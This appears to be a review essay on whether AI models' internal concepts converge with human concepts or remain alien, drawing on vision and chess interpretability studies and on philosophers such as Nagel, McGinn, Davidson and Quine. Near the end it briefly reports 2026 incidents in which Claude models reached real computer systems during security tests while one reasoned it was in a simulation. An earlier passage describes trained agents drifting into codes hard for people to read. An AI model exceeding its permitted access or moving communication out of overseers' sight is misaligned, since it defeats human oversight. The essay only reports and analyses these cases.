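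Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, question both results. The shortest connecting network always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbor. In the vision and language models they studied, these links made up about 88% of the links the two models shared, so the global measure mostly repeated the local one. They also show that correcting for the choice of the best layers can remove a trend. In one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend in CKA kept its direction after correction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

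The local agreement may also be coarser than it sounds. With 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbors of a photograph of a car may just be the few other vehicles in the collection. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Back into Plato's Cave* that with millions of items, the vision model's neighbors may be cars in the same pose while the language model's are captions about the same make of car, so the two sets differ even though both are sensible. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the score between vision and language models for ten neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. Agreement between vision and language models stayed stable when the number of neighbors was set to 1% of the collection's size.

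Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this collapse to the fact that an item's ten nearest neighbors are closer to it in a bigger collection. The collapse still matters for concepts, because comparing items at smaller distances tests finer distinctions. Vision and language models both seem to separate cars from other things but to group the cars differently. People already have these broad categories, so agreement on them provides little evidence about the machine-only region, where one would expect to find distinctions that people do not make.

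Two further criticisms concern what the hypothesis means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what the models are supposed to converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that without a better account of what gives a representation its content, supporters of the hypothesis may mistake spurious correlations for representations of the world.

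### From agreement between models to agreement with people

If the strong form of the hypothesis is true, all capable networks end up with the same concepts. Their overlap with people might still not grow, because the machines could all move away from C_H together. For example, two chess programs from rival companies might arrive at the same concept because it helps win games, even though no human player has it.

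The view extends to people only if human minds are also converging on the same concepts, or already have them. Huh and colleagues offer some support for this. They note that brains and networks face similar problems in making sense of images and sounds. They also estimated how similar colors are to each other from how often they occur together, once in images and once in text, and both results resembled the layout of colors in human perception. But they acknowledge that AI researchers often try to imitate human abilities, which alone could make networks human-like even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

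Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, tested the premise. They tried to predict each of more than 200,000 dimensions, or directions along which the activations of vision networks vary, from the activations of other networks. They call a dimension universal if they can predict it well from most other networks. Then they tried to predict the same dimensions from the brain activity of eight people who had looked at 872 photographs in a scanner.

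Chen and Bonner found that most dimensions were specific to one network and had no clear counterpart in the brain. The few universal dimensions were also the most brain-like. The rank correlation between universality and similarity to the brain was 0.61 for networks that differed only in their random starting point, 0.65 for different architectures and 0.68 for different training tasks. Part of this correlation arises because the dimensions along which a network varies most tend to be both more universal and more brain-like. Controlling for this lowered the correlations to between 0.29 and 0.40. Keeping only the five or ten most universal dimensions of each network caused almost no loss of similarity to the brain.

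This is good evidence that the features vision networks share with each other are also shared with human vision. But Chen and Bonner point out that a dimension is universal only relative to a set of networks. If somebody trained a set of networks to count red pixels, red-pixel counting would be universal among them. The networks they studied all came from the computer vision community and learned from natural images. A match with activity in the visual cortex also does not show that the person has a concept, since the brain may register a difference that the person never uses to sort anything.

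Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, come closer to concepts by asking people what the dimensions of vision models mean. They reduced each of 162 models to 50 dimensions, using 22,248 photographs of everyday objects. Volunteers looked at the 64 images that scored highest on a dimension and reported whether the images shared a meaning, an appearance, both or neither. The volunteers found no pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. They reported that 80% of the most universal dimensions had to do with meaning, such as animals or food.

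Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out, with a correlation of 0.76. In a separate test, further training to match human similarity judgments made eight of the nine models more universal.

Mahner and colleagues found that a model's universality had almost no correlation with its number of parameters (0.08) or its accuracy at classifying images (−0.04), which counts against automatic convergence. Huh and colleagues found that competent vision models agree more, but they compared each model with others of similar competence, while Mahner and colleagues compared it with all 162. Both results could be true if strong models are growing more alike without becoming more similar to the whole population. In that case, nothing indicates that they are moving toward what people share with ordinary models.

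Second, the dimensions specific to one model contributed as much to its overall pattern of similarities as the universal ones did, so people could not interpret a substantial part of these models. Convergence has not eliminated these dimensions, but it would be premature to call them alien. Some of what people could not interpret may reflect how Mahner and colleagues split the models into dimensions, and 64 pictures give people little to learn from.

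### A chess network that seems to drift away

The most direct evidence for divergence comes from the chess study by Lomasov and colleagues, who examined a grandmaster-level network with 270 million parameters that does not search ahead. Chess experts had already labeled positions for six human concepts, including control of the center and knight outposts (secure squares for a knight deep in the opponent's half). The researchers trained probes on four of the network's 18 layers to detect whether each concept was present. Accuracy fell from as much as 85% in the early layers to typically 50–65% by layer 15, and guessing would give about 50%. The researchers conclude that the network's representations become alien in its deeper layers.

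The numbers do not establish that, because a probe's accuracy measures what the probe managed to learn and so sets only a lower limit on what the layer contains. Lomasov and colleagues' results illustrate the difference. Two of their three probes read only the activations at the point where the network evaluates a move, while the third reads the activations for the whole position. With the right settings, the third could reproduce the second exactly, so it need not do worse. Yet on ordinary chess positions it scored between 57% and 67%, against 71% to 82% for the second. The information was there, but the more flexible probe failed to extract it, perhaps because it had too few examples to learn from. All three probes could similarly miss a concept in the deeper layers, for instance if it were spread over many activations or stored in a form that a weighted sum cannot read.

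The network may also have already used the concept by then. Its last layers have to produce an evaluation of a move, and they can do so without representing a consideration that has already affected the choice. Similarly, a player who chose a move to control the center can announce it without mentioning the center. In that case the network uses the human concept, and the deeper layers contain only its consequences.

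Lomasov and colleagues add a test on Chess960, a variant in which the pieces start in random places. Probes trained on ordinary chess were less accurate there, falling from 84% to 72% for knight outposts. They infer that the network relies on memorized patterns and lacks the abstract concept. This is plausible, since the network also plays much worse at Chess960. But the probes, like the network, were trained on ordinary positions, so some of the memorized patterns may be in the probes. Probes trained only on Chess960 did no better on most concepts, though they had just 240 positions to learn from.

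The probes used on the chess transformer searched only for concepts that people already have, so they could not have detected a machine-only concept, let alone shown that nobody could learn it. To find alien concepts in the deeper layers, researchers would have to identify something there that changes the network's moves and then try to teach it to strong players. Schut and colleagues did this with AlphaZero, and grandmasters learned some of the concepts the team found. So far, the chess transformer is evidence that human concepts become harder to detect in the later layers of one network, but we don't know what takes their place.

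### Whether the overlap grows with capability

Hewitt and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that the gap between human and machine concepts will not close. First, machines make mistakes that people cannot make sense of. For example, changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's answer, and Hewitt and colleagues expect such cases to persist. Second, superhuman systems will widen the gap, because by definition people do not yet know how to do what those systems do.

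The first reason shows that machines and people process some inputs differently, but a fragile response may not involve a concept at all. The second reason, greater ability, makes new machine concepts likely but does not guarantee them. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at multiplication but has no concept that its user lacks.

An older conjecture also predicts a turning point. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), the safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes the ideas of Chris Olah, an interpretability pioneer then at OpenAI. In his account, the abstractions inside networks become more human-like as the networks improve, then increasingly alien as they surpass human ability. Hubinger warns at the start that this is his interpretation and may not be what Olah believes. The conjecture is best treated as a hypothesis to test.

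The convergence view, the view of Hewitt and colleagues, and the Olah conjecture are all consistent with a growing overlap between human and machine concepts while machines are catching up with people, so the growth of recent years doesn't show which is right. They differ about what happens to the overlap once machines have overtaken the best humans at a task.

They may also be counting different things. Suppose a machine has 100 concepts and shares 60 of them with a particular person, and its successor has 300 and shares 90. The number of shared concepts has grown by half, but their share of the machine's concepts has fallen from 60% to 30%, and the number of concepts only the machine has rose from 40 to 210. Researchers will therefore report convergence if they look for human concepts in the new machine, but divergence if they try to explain its decisions.

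A decisive study would make both measurements on a series of systems that perform the same task, ranging from well below the best humans to well above them. It would hold C_H fixed, because human concepts grow too. For each system, researchers would first test how many of the human concepts it contains and uses, applying the same probes at every layer and checking that removing a concept changes the system's behavior. They would then measure how much of that behavior the human concepts together can predict. If the unexplained part keeps shrinking after the systems pass human level, the convergence view is right. If it shrinks up to that point and then grows, Hewitt and colleagues and the Olah conjecture are right, at least for that task. A growing unexplained part could still consist of sheer computation, so researchers would also have to look for reusable concepts in it and try to teach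 them.

The choice of systems also matters, because language models learn from human writing and could pick up human concepts from it even if nothing about the world itself led systems to particular concepts. Systems that learn without human examples, as AlphaZero did, provide a cleaner test of whether the world alone is enough to produce convergence.

Existing studies cover only pieces of this. Koepke and colleagues compared 55 language models of different generations with a vision model. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, agreement leveled off among recent models, and the trend line from older models predicted their scores worse than a simple average. On two tests closer to plain text prediction, the old trend partly continued. But the study compared machines only with machines, and it used the same vision model throughout. AlphaZero did pass human level during training. Its activations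 tracked Stockfish's threat score more closely at first and less closely later, as the Olah conjecture predicts, but this result covers a single concept, which programmers had written as a formula.

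## The view that some machine concepts cannot be translated

Teaching would shrink the machine-only region, as would convergence, which requires no effort. On a third view, part of the region would remain whatever people did, because some machine concepts are alien. This view assumes that it makes sense to speak of untranslatable concepts, which the philosopher Donald Davidson denied. Alien concepts need not be common for the view to hold. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think such concepts threaten interpretability only if they are also vital to a model's behavior, and a model might have one but hardly use it.

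The idea that a mind may be unable to form certain concepts is much older than today's neural networks. Its best-known defenses come from the philosophy of mind.

### Nagel's bat

The philosopher Thomas Nagel (1974), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, argued that some facts lie beyond human concepts. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Bats have experiences, so there is something it is like to be a bat.
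2. Most bats perceive the world mainly by sonar, which does not work like any human sense. There is no reason to think it feels like anything people can experience or imagine.
3. People imagine things using material from their own experience. Someone who pictures having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic learns only what it would be like for a person to behave like a bat.
4. People can therefore form only a schematic idea of a bat's experience, for example that it includes some version of hunger.
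5. The missing detail is still real. Martians might form an equally schematic idea of human experience, and they would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing more to it.

Nagel concludes that people can have reason to accept that certain facts exist without being able to state or understand them. Humans might never understand some facts, even if the species lasted forever, because human minds cannot work with the concepts they require.

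Nagel's argument about the bat concerns experience, not the external world. He says that a Martian who could not see could still understand lightning as a physical phenomenon, because there is more to lightning than how it looks. He adds that this Martian would never understand the human concept of lightning, which is tied to human vision. But if a concept is a way of grouping cases, a Martian with a suitable instrument could learn to pick out lightning as well as anyone. Machine concepts that group chess positions or molecules are similar, so Nagel's argument gives little reason to think that people cannot learn them. It would be more relevant if some machine concepts depended on the machine's own experiences.

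Nagel also thinks the barrier is a matter of degree. Some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and knowing what that is like might help someone imagine a bat's sonar. Nagel proposes an "objective phenomenology", a way of describing experiences to beings who cannot have them. Someone blind from birth might learn much more about seeing from it than from the remark that red is like the sound of a trumpet, although Nagel expects it would always leave something out.

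### Cognitive closure

Fifteen years later, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn called such limits "cognitive closure". A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to grasp that property. A monkey may be able to grasp properties that a rat cannot, and a person may be able to grasp properties that a monkey cannot. A property can be real even if some minds are closed to it, just as electrons are real even though monkeys have no concept of them.

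McGinn also describes an imaginary mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. Such a mind could never form the concept of an atom, but it might still notice that the behavior of matter needed explaining. It would be permanently baffled, and it might mistake its own limits for a mystery in nature. McGinn argues that people are in this position with regard to consciousness:

1. Some natural property of the brain, P, explains how the brain produces consciousness.
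2. Introspection reveals conscious states but not how they depend on the brain, so it cannot supply a concept of P.
3. The senses present the brain as an object in space, and no spatial property would make it clear why a brain is conscious. So nobody could perceive P.
4. Scientists also infer things they cannot perceive, such as molecules, but they do so to explain what they observe. What they observe in a brain is physical and needs only a physical explanation, so such inferences will never lead to P.
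5. People have no other way to form concepts of the brain and consciousness. They are therefore closed to P.

This closure may be only relative, meaning that another kind of mind could understand P even though people cannot. McGinn suggests a mind that thinks about brains the way people think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection. Greater intelligence alone would not help our descendants if they still formed concepts as we do. An alien concept would also involve relative closure, since the machine has the concept and people do not. The case for alien concepts can draw on McGinn's idea that the obstacle might be how people form concepts, however clever or patient they are.

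In reply, Vlerick and Boudry's *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) distinguishes having a correct theory from finding it intuitive. Physicists can describe a particle that is in two places at once and predict its behavior accurately, even if nobody can imagine what that would be like. Being baffled by consciousness therefore does not show that humans cannot find the correct theory of it. They concede that this does not prove humans can find the correct theory for every phenomenon.

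Their reply is less effective against McGinn's claim about inference, which concerns where concepts come from, not how puzzling they feel. But that claim does not carry over to machines. According to McGinn, scientists do not need P to explain anything they observe in a brain. A machine concept, however, affects what the machine does, so the machine's behavior is evidence about the concept.

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, give the example of a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Mathematicians can work out how many corners and edges it has, though they probably cannot picture it. They have the concept by the working definition, because they can apply it to new cases. A concept would be alien only if people could not even learn to use it.

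Boudry and colleagues also object that arguments for closure consider only the unaided brain. People think with the help of instruments, mathematics, computers and other people. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does. Anyone who claims that people are closed to something should therefore show that no combination of these aids would bring them closer to understanding it.

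That is a fair demand to make of McGinn, who claims that people could not understand P even in principle. But a concept is alien if nobody can translate or teach it in practice. Boudry and colleagues expect that reaching any limit on human knowledge would feel like needing more and more effort to learn less and less. A concept that would take several lifetimes to teach would therefore be alien. Collective understanding is only a partial answer, because C_H belongs to one interpreter, and a large team might explain a model without any of its members having the model's concept.

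### Xeno-representations

*Xeno-Interpretability*, published in September 2026, applies this idea to large language models. It defines a xeno-representation as an internal distinction that a model represents and uses but for which no adequate human concept exists. An unfamiliar combination of familiar ideas, such as a mermaid, does not count, because people can understand it using concepts they already have.

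They write M for all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, H for the part of M that people can adequately relate to their own concepts, and X for the rest. M is close to C_M, but H is not C_H. H contains only representations that the model has, so it leaves out human concepts the model lacks, such as a chess player's concept of a tired opponent. Nor is H quite the same as the overlap, C_M ∩ C_H. It presumably includes machine concepts that an interpreter does not have yet but could easily build from familiar ones. If C_A is again the set of alien concepts, then

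C_A ⊆ X ⊆ C_M \ C_H

So every xeno-representation is machine-only, but it need not be alien, because someone may later develop an adequate concept for it. The researchers hope for partial translation and, where possible, eventual understanding.

The researchers expect xeno-representations mainly because training rewards structures that help a model predict, whether or not people can understand them. Neural networks can provably approximate very broad classes of functions, and the theorems do not require that people be able to understand those functions. The researchers accept that models trained on human writing should share many concepts with people, but they see no reason why everything useful inside a model should be a shared concept.

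They imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a picture whose apparent subject turns out to be part of the background. "Violated expectation" roughly describes all four, but the model might be grouping them by something more precise for which people have no concept.

Training several AI agents to cooperate could also make their concepts harder for people to translate. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites experiments in which agents learned to communicate from scratch and performed a task almost perfectly, using a code that people found hard to interpret. In other experiments, agents started with human language and drifted away from it when training rewarded only success at the task.

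These experiments are evidence that training can make communication less readable. They do not show that the concepts behind it are unfamiliar, since ordinary messages can be written in code. The dispute is about what trained networks actually represent, and the theorems describe only what networks could represent.

### Why researchers mostly find human concepts

An obvious objection is that interpretability research keeps finding familiar concepts inside models, such as sentiment, refusal, places and truth. Proponents of the view compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why such a large universe shows no sign of extraterrestrials. They answer that interpretability has mostly looked where human concepts are.

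Like probes, many methods need a human concept to start from, such as one that the user defines, an entry in a fixed list of objects and textures, or a written description of a personality trait. These methods can succeed only by finding something in C_M ∩ C_H. A thousand successes would show that the overlap is large, but not how large C_M \ C_H is. Even when a method needs no labels, as with sparse autoencoders, researchers commonly judge the results by whether people can label them, so a feature that nobody can label looks like a fault in the tool.

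This answers the objection, though it does not show that alien concepts exist. The vision study by Mahner and colleagues supports the point about bias, because they did not start from human labels and they found many dimensions that volunteers could not interpret.

As a remedy, *Xeno-Interpretability* proposes that researchers first look for stable structures that affect a model's behavior and work out what they mean later. This avoids deciding in advance which concepts to look for, but researchers must still decide what form a concept could take. Human assumptions would therefore still influence the results, as they do with sparse autoencoders. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the interpreter's theories influence every stage, beginning with how researchers formulate the problem.

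### The cardinality argument

*Xeno-Interpretability* also contains a mathematical argument that a network's states have more properties than anyone could describe. Let Z be the set of states that the network's activations could be in at some point in its computation. A property is any way of dividing these states into those that have it and those that do not, so every subset of Z is a property. The argument compares the number of properties with the number of descriptions:

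1. A description is a finite string of symbols. One could list all possible descriptions, starting with the shortest and putting those of equal length in alphabetical order.
2. Suppose that Z is infinite, as it would be if activations could take any real value, and choose an endless sequence of different states z_1, z_2, z_3 and so on.
3. Take any list of properties P_1, P_2, P_3 and so on. Define a new property D that z_1 has exactly when it lacks P_1, that z_2 has exactly when it lacks P_2, and so on. D differs from every property on the list.
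4. So no list can contain every property, although a list can contain every description. Some properties therefore have no description.

The reasoning is valid and goes back to the mathematician Georg Cantor. But most of these properties are arbitrary divisions that the network neither tracks nor uses, so they are not representations. The researchers accept this and treat which properties a trained model represents as an empirical question.

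The undescribed properties cannot include any xeno-representation that their method might find. To study a representation, researchers have to specify it by its coordinates or by a procedure that detects it. For example, they can write a direction through 4,096 activations as 4,096 numbers, to whatever precision the network uses. This list is a finite description, even if nobody knows what the direction represents.

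The argument would also apply to a thermometer, which people understand. If the mercury can stand at any height within a range, there are more sets of heights than descriptions. The human brain would likewise have more sets of states than descriptions if its states varied continuously, and machines are as limited to finite descriptions as people are. So the argument does not show any difference between C_M and C_H.

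Finally, real networks store numbers with limited precision, so Z is finite. If it has N states, there are 2^N properties, and one can describe any of them by listing the states that have it. The researchers concede this and say that for real networks the gap is in length and complexity.

Part of the argument still holds in this form. Suppose each activation can take 256 values. Four activations then have 256^4 possible states, or about 4.3 billion, and specifying an arbitrary property of them takes one yes-or-no answer for each state. Because there are so few short descriptions, fewer than one property in a thousand has a description that saves more than ten of those answers.

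A network's representations are not arbitrary properties, however, because the network has to compute them with a fixed number of parameters. One can therefore always describe a distinction it uses by writing out the whole network and pointing to the relevant part. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that description is far too long to help anyone. Even a concept with a much shorter description could be alien in practice if that description ran to thousands of pages.

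Counting properties cannot show whether any trained model has a concept like this. The length of a description also depends on what the reader already knows, as with the odd-number rule.

### Locating a representation and interpreting it

More usefully, *Xeno-Interpretability* distinguishes between locating a representation and interpreting it. Researchers have located a representation when they can specify where it is, measure when it is active and change it with predictable effects. To interpret it, they must also say in human terms what it distinguishes.

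For example, researchers might find a direction that is active for certain mathematical proofs, pieces of music and social interactions. Strengthening it would change the model's word choice and planning, and suppressing it would remove these effects. They could establish all this without knowing what the direction represents.

Methods that put activations into words, such as natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens, might help if the content can be expressed in words, but the researchers are interested in content that can't be. For such content, even a model with complete access to its own workings might be able to report only which inputs activate the direction, what the direction resembles and what it does.

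Locating a representation is useful even before anyone understands it, because an engineer could monitor or suppress a direction that precedes harmful actions. The researchers argue that control may sometimes have to come before understanding.

Enough facts about a representation may also amount to an interpretation of it. Suppose someone studies the proofs and pieces of music until they can tell which new ones will activate the direction. By the working definition, they now have the concept, even if they cannot define it. If nobody can learn to do this and only the measuring procedure can sort new cases, people can detect the concept but do not have it. This would be true of an alien concept that researchers had located.

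### Testing for an alien concept

*Xeno-Interpretability* proposes three conditions for identifying a xeno-representation:

- Stability: researchers can find the same structure again across a defined range of contexts.
- Causal effect: changing the structure changes what the model computes or does.
- Weak or unstable labels: the available methods of interpretation give poor or shifting accounts of the structure's meaning, although the structure itself stays the same.

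For the causal condition, let r be the strength of the representation and Y some measurable result, such as whether the model refuses a request. Researchers set r to a value r_0, then raise it by δ, and check whether

P(Y | do(r = r_0 + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(r = r_0))

Here "do" means that the researchers set the value themselves instead of observing it. They should compare the effect with the effects of changes along random directions, because almost any large disturbance can alter a model's output. They should also confirm the effect on new data, since anyone who searches through enough structures and outcomes will find some striking effects by chance.

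The researchers report no case that passes. Their catalog of xeno-representations, with names such as "echoid" and "xenofold", is hypothetical. They also discuss incidents in 2026 in which Claude models reached real computer systems during security tests. One model's reasoning repeatedly included the claim that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence to the contrary. The researchers decline to treat this as evidence of a xeno-representation.

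Two results from other groups come closer to showing that some machine concepts cannot be translated. Mahner and colleagues measured how much their uninterpreted dimensions contributed to a model's pattern of similarities, but not what the model would do without them. Kim's remark that no grandmaster learned some of AlphaZero's concepts is based on four grandmasters and one teaching method.

A structure that met all three conditions might still not be alien, as the researchers' own example of an echoid shows. Activating it makes distant words in a text more likely to share a feature of their spelling, perhaps a particular letter. Until somebody noticed this, people would probably offer a series of poor labels for a stable structure with a real effect. The echoid would then meet all three conditions, even though one sentence can describe it completely. The third condition measures how well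 current methods work, so a better guess can reverse the result.

Failure to find a label is weaker evidence that a concept is alien when labelers often fail on concepts that people can learn. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 machine-only concepts, 50 are alien, and labelers fail on all 50. If they also fail on 60% of the other 950, there are 620 failures in total, and the chance that an unlabeled concept is alien is 8%, up from 5% before anyone tried to label it. If they failed on 5% of the learnable concepts instead, the chance would be about 51%.

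Labelers can fail to translate a concept for many ordinary reasons. The tool may have cut one concept into pieces or mixed two together. The labelers may have seen too few examples, or considered only short labels. They may lack a simpler concept they need to learn first, or the model may be using information they cannot perceive, as with attribute c in the odd-number example. Trying again with similar labelers and the same tool adds little evidence, because they are likely to fail for the same reason.

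Researchers could estimate the failure rate directly by training small networks to use concepts that people can certainly learn but might not guess, such as the odd-number rule for ten attributes. They would then give those networks to the same labelers without telling them the answer. If the labelers recovered nearly all of these concepts, their failure to identify a structure in a real model would be much better evidence that the structure was alien. Researchers could then try to teach it to people, starting with any simpler concepts that it seemed to require.

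## The view that the picture of two sets is mistaken

The three views above all accept that there are two sets of concepts to compare. Critics reject this for several unrelated reasons. Davidson doubted that anyone could recognize a scheme of concepts they could not translate. Other critics doubt that what researchers find inside networks should be called concepts, or think that concepts differ too gradually to be members of a set.

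### Davidson's argument

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued against the idea that different cultures or scientific eras see the world through systems of concepts that cannot be translated into one another. He noticed that people who claim this tend to undermine their own claim. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, held that the Hopi language contains a metaphysics too alien to be matched with English, but he used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean.

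The main argument runs as follows:

1. People who can translate each other's languages may share a conceptual scheme. A completely different scheme would belong to a language that we could not translate at all.
2. To call something a language without translating it, we need some other test. The usual proposals are that a scheme organizes the world or experience, or that it fits them.
3. One can organize only something that has parts. A person can organize the shoes and shirts in a closet, but not the closet itself. A language that organized experience would have to pick out parts of it, such as losing a button or hearing an oboe, so it would be very like our own.
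4. A theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory. A different scheme would then be one that is "largely true but not translatable."
5. We do not understand truth independently of translation. Davidson relies here on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth to produce statements like "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white." The second half of the statement translates the first into a language we know.
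6. So neither proposal provides a test, and we cannot make sense of a completely untranslatable scheme.

Davidson then considers schemes that we could translate only in part. Suppose a friend sees a ketch, a type of sailing boat, and admires the "yawl," which is another type. The friend may have mistaken the boat or may use the word differently. A difference in usage is more plausible if the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, but no general principle settles such cases. If we know neither what a speaker means nor what the speaker believes, we can begin only by assuming that the speaker is right about most things. Davidson concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from our own. He adds that it would be equally wrong to say that everybody shares one scheme.

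Davidson's argument counts only against a C_M that has almost nothing in common with C_H, and none of the other three views requires that. Davidson accepts that one language may contain predicates that nothing in another language matches. Such a gap makes sense when the two languages pick out the same objects and most translation succeeds. The odd-number rule is an example, because the person and the machine sort the same eight objects and we can say exactly which ones the machine groups together.

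Success at a task can also be evidence that a machine has concepts, even without a translation. The rules of chess determine who won, so people can see that a program distinguishes good positions from bad ones before they know how it does so. Davidson could reply that people describe winning in their own terms, so this evidence still depends on something shared. That seems right, and it means that machine-only concepts will be easiest to recognize in tasks where people and machines share a standard of success.

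Davidson also imagines a chain of translations in which we could translate Saturnian and Saturnians could translate Plutonian, but we could not translate Plutonian ourselves. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating at all. Researchers who use one model to explain a second model's concepts have the same problem, so they need an independent check, such as whether the explanation helps them predict what the second model will do.

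### Nagel's reply

Nagel replied to Davidson in the 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*, and Edward (2009) reconstructs the exchange in *Nagel on Conceivability*. Nagel takes Davidson to be committed to the claim that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of. He objects by imagining people with a permanent mental age of nine, who can never understand some truths because they cannot acquire the necessary concepts. There might equally be beings whose minds are as far above ours as ours are above those people's. We could say in general terms that there is something these beings understand, but we could not acquire the more specific concepts.

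A permanent nine-year-old who denied that anyone could have such concepts would plainly be wrong. But the example damages Davidson's view less than it seems to, because the nine-year-olds understand much of what other people say, and that background of successful translation makes a local failure intelligible.

Edward instead complains that Nagel never addresses Davidson's reason for tying truth to translation. Nagel explains why it is natural to believe in truths beyond our understanding, but Davidson knew he was departing from the natural view and thought he had an argument for doing so.

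Edward gives another example. A child who knows how to play chess watches a game in which one player resigns. The players explain that the other side could have forced checkmate in four moves, and show it on the board. The child knows every concept in the explanation, including "king" and "move," but cannot follow it. Tests show that the child will only ever understand simpler cases. Davidson can therefore hold that our language can express every truth while accepting that we will never understand some of them.

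Davidson's argument is about whether a translation exists at all, so it does not rule out alien concepts whose translations are too long or difficult for anyone to follow. Machine concepts could be alien in this way.

### Whether there is one correct translation

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine, whose work Davidson draws on, raised the opposite worry, that there may be too many translations. In Quine's best-known example, a linguist hears speakers of an unfamiliar language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit," but it might also mean "undetached part of a rabbit," because one is never present without the other. Pointing does not settle the question, and neither does asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one, because the linguist can adjust the translation of "same" to fit either meaning. Quine concluded that no fact makes one of these translations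 the correct one. We naturally choose the familiar one because, as Quine writes in a line that Davidson quotes, "we are bound to adapt any alien pattern to our own."

Something similar can happen with a network. Suppose that one layer stores the width w and height h of a rectangle, and later layers compute the area, wh. Someone could just as well describe that layer as storing the sum s = w + h and the difference d = w − h. Each pair of numbers determines the other, and the area is also

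(s² − d²)/4

Both descriptions predict every output. The first gives a simpler formula, which is a reason to prefer it but does not prove that the network's concepts are width and height. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists as open questions whether researchers should look for a single correct way to break up a network, and what determines the content of its representations.

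Quine's rabbit example poses little problem if concepts are ways of grouping cases, because two descriptions that always group cases the same way then describe the same concept. Someone who learned either translation of "gavagai" could predict equally well when speakers would say it.

The rectangle is more troublesome, because width and sum group rectangles differently. A 2-by-6 rectangle and a 4-by-4 one have the same sum but different widths. Unlike Quine's linguist, researchers can look inside the network for evidence. If another part of the network uses the width alone, perhaps to determine whether the rectangle fits through a gap, that favors the first description. But such evidence may not always single out one description, and then there is no definite list of what C_M contains.

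### The charge of reification

Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026), in *Reify This*, accuse interpretability researchers of reification, which means treating an abstraction as if it were a thing. They compare the field to early research on IQ. Psychologists such as Charles Spearman used factor analysis, which condenses the correlations among many test scores into a few underlying variables. They took the main variable to be intelligence itself. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected that factor analysis produces such a variable from any collection of measurements.

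If someone takes ten unrelated measurements of each of twenty people, chance correlations will typically make the largest component account for about a quarter of the variation. With unlimited data, it would account for only a tenth. A researcher who didn't know this might name the component and start looking for its causes.

Weatherby and colleagues describe a sparse autoencoder as a modern, more computationally demanding form of factor analysis, whose results somebody still has to interpret. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, read texts that activated a feature and propose a label. In later experiments by other researchers, the phrase "Homer takes us on an epic journey" received the label "numeric values and related words." Weatherby and colleagues say that for every clean example there are hundreds or thousands of senseless ones. They also point out that researchers at different labs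 disagree about what internal representations are and how to find them.

A bad label does not show that a feature is unreal, because the labeler may have failed. The picture of two sets also does not depend on sparse autoencoders. Schut and colleagues used another method to find their chess concepts in AlphaZero, and the grandmasters' progress with those concepts would be hard to explain if they were only artifacts of the researchers' statistics.

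The best reply is that researchers can change a feature and see what happens. Anthropic found one that was active for pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and for its name in several languages. When researchers held the corresponding internal numbers fixed and asked Claude what it was, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Nobody can set a person's general intelligence to a chosen value and watch the test scores change, so the comparison with IQ fails here. Weatherby and colleagues call the example cherry-picked and say it provides a toehold for controlling the model, not real interpretation, but a feature has to affect the model to provide even that.

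The experiment still does not establish that Claude has the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. Forcing a feature to an unusual value can produce behavior that the feature never causes when the model reads ordinary text. Stronger evidence would come from removing the feature while the model answers ordinary questions and finding that it gets worse at questions about this bridge but not at questions about other bridges. And one success is little evidence about the rest of the roughly 10 million features that Anthropic reported.

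Interventions also can't show where one concept ends and the next begins. The 2026 post *belief manifolds and how to steer along them* reports that researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire found that sparse autoencoder features "tile" manifolds, or continuous surfaces in activation space. Suppose a model represents temperature along a smooth curve. One autoencoder might divide the curve into five features, from "freezing" to "hot," and another might divide it into eight. Changing any of these features could alter the model's answers, even though the autoencoder set the boundaries.

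*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that the claim that models consist of features is probably true in its weaker versions and probably false in its strong ones. This matters for the proposal to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one, because if the strong versions are false, even a very long list might omit part of what drives the model's behavior. C_M would then be a real but incomplete description of the model.

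### Artifacts of processing

A pattern that affects a model may not be a discovery about the world. The philosopher Cameron Buckner raised this problem in 2020 while discussing adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Experiments had suggested that networks were responding to patterns that people cannot make sense of but that help predict the right answer on ordinary data. Buckner asked whether these patterns are real features of the world that people have missed or artifacts of how networks process data. He argued that researchers need a theory of such artifacts to tell the difference.

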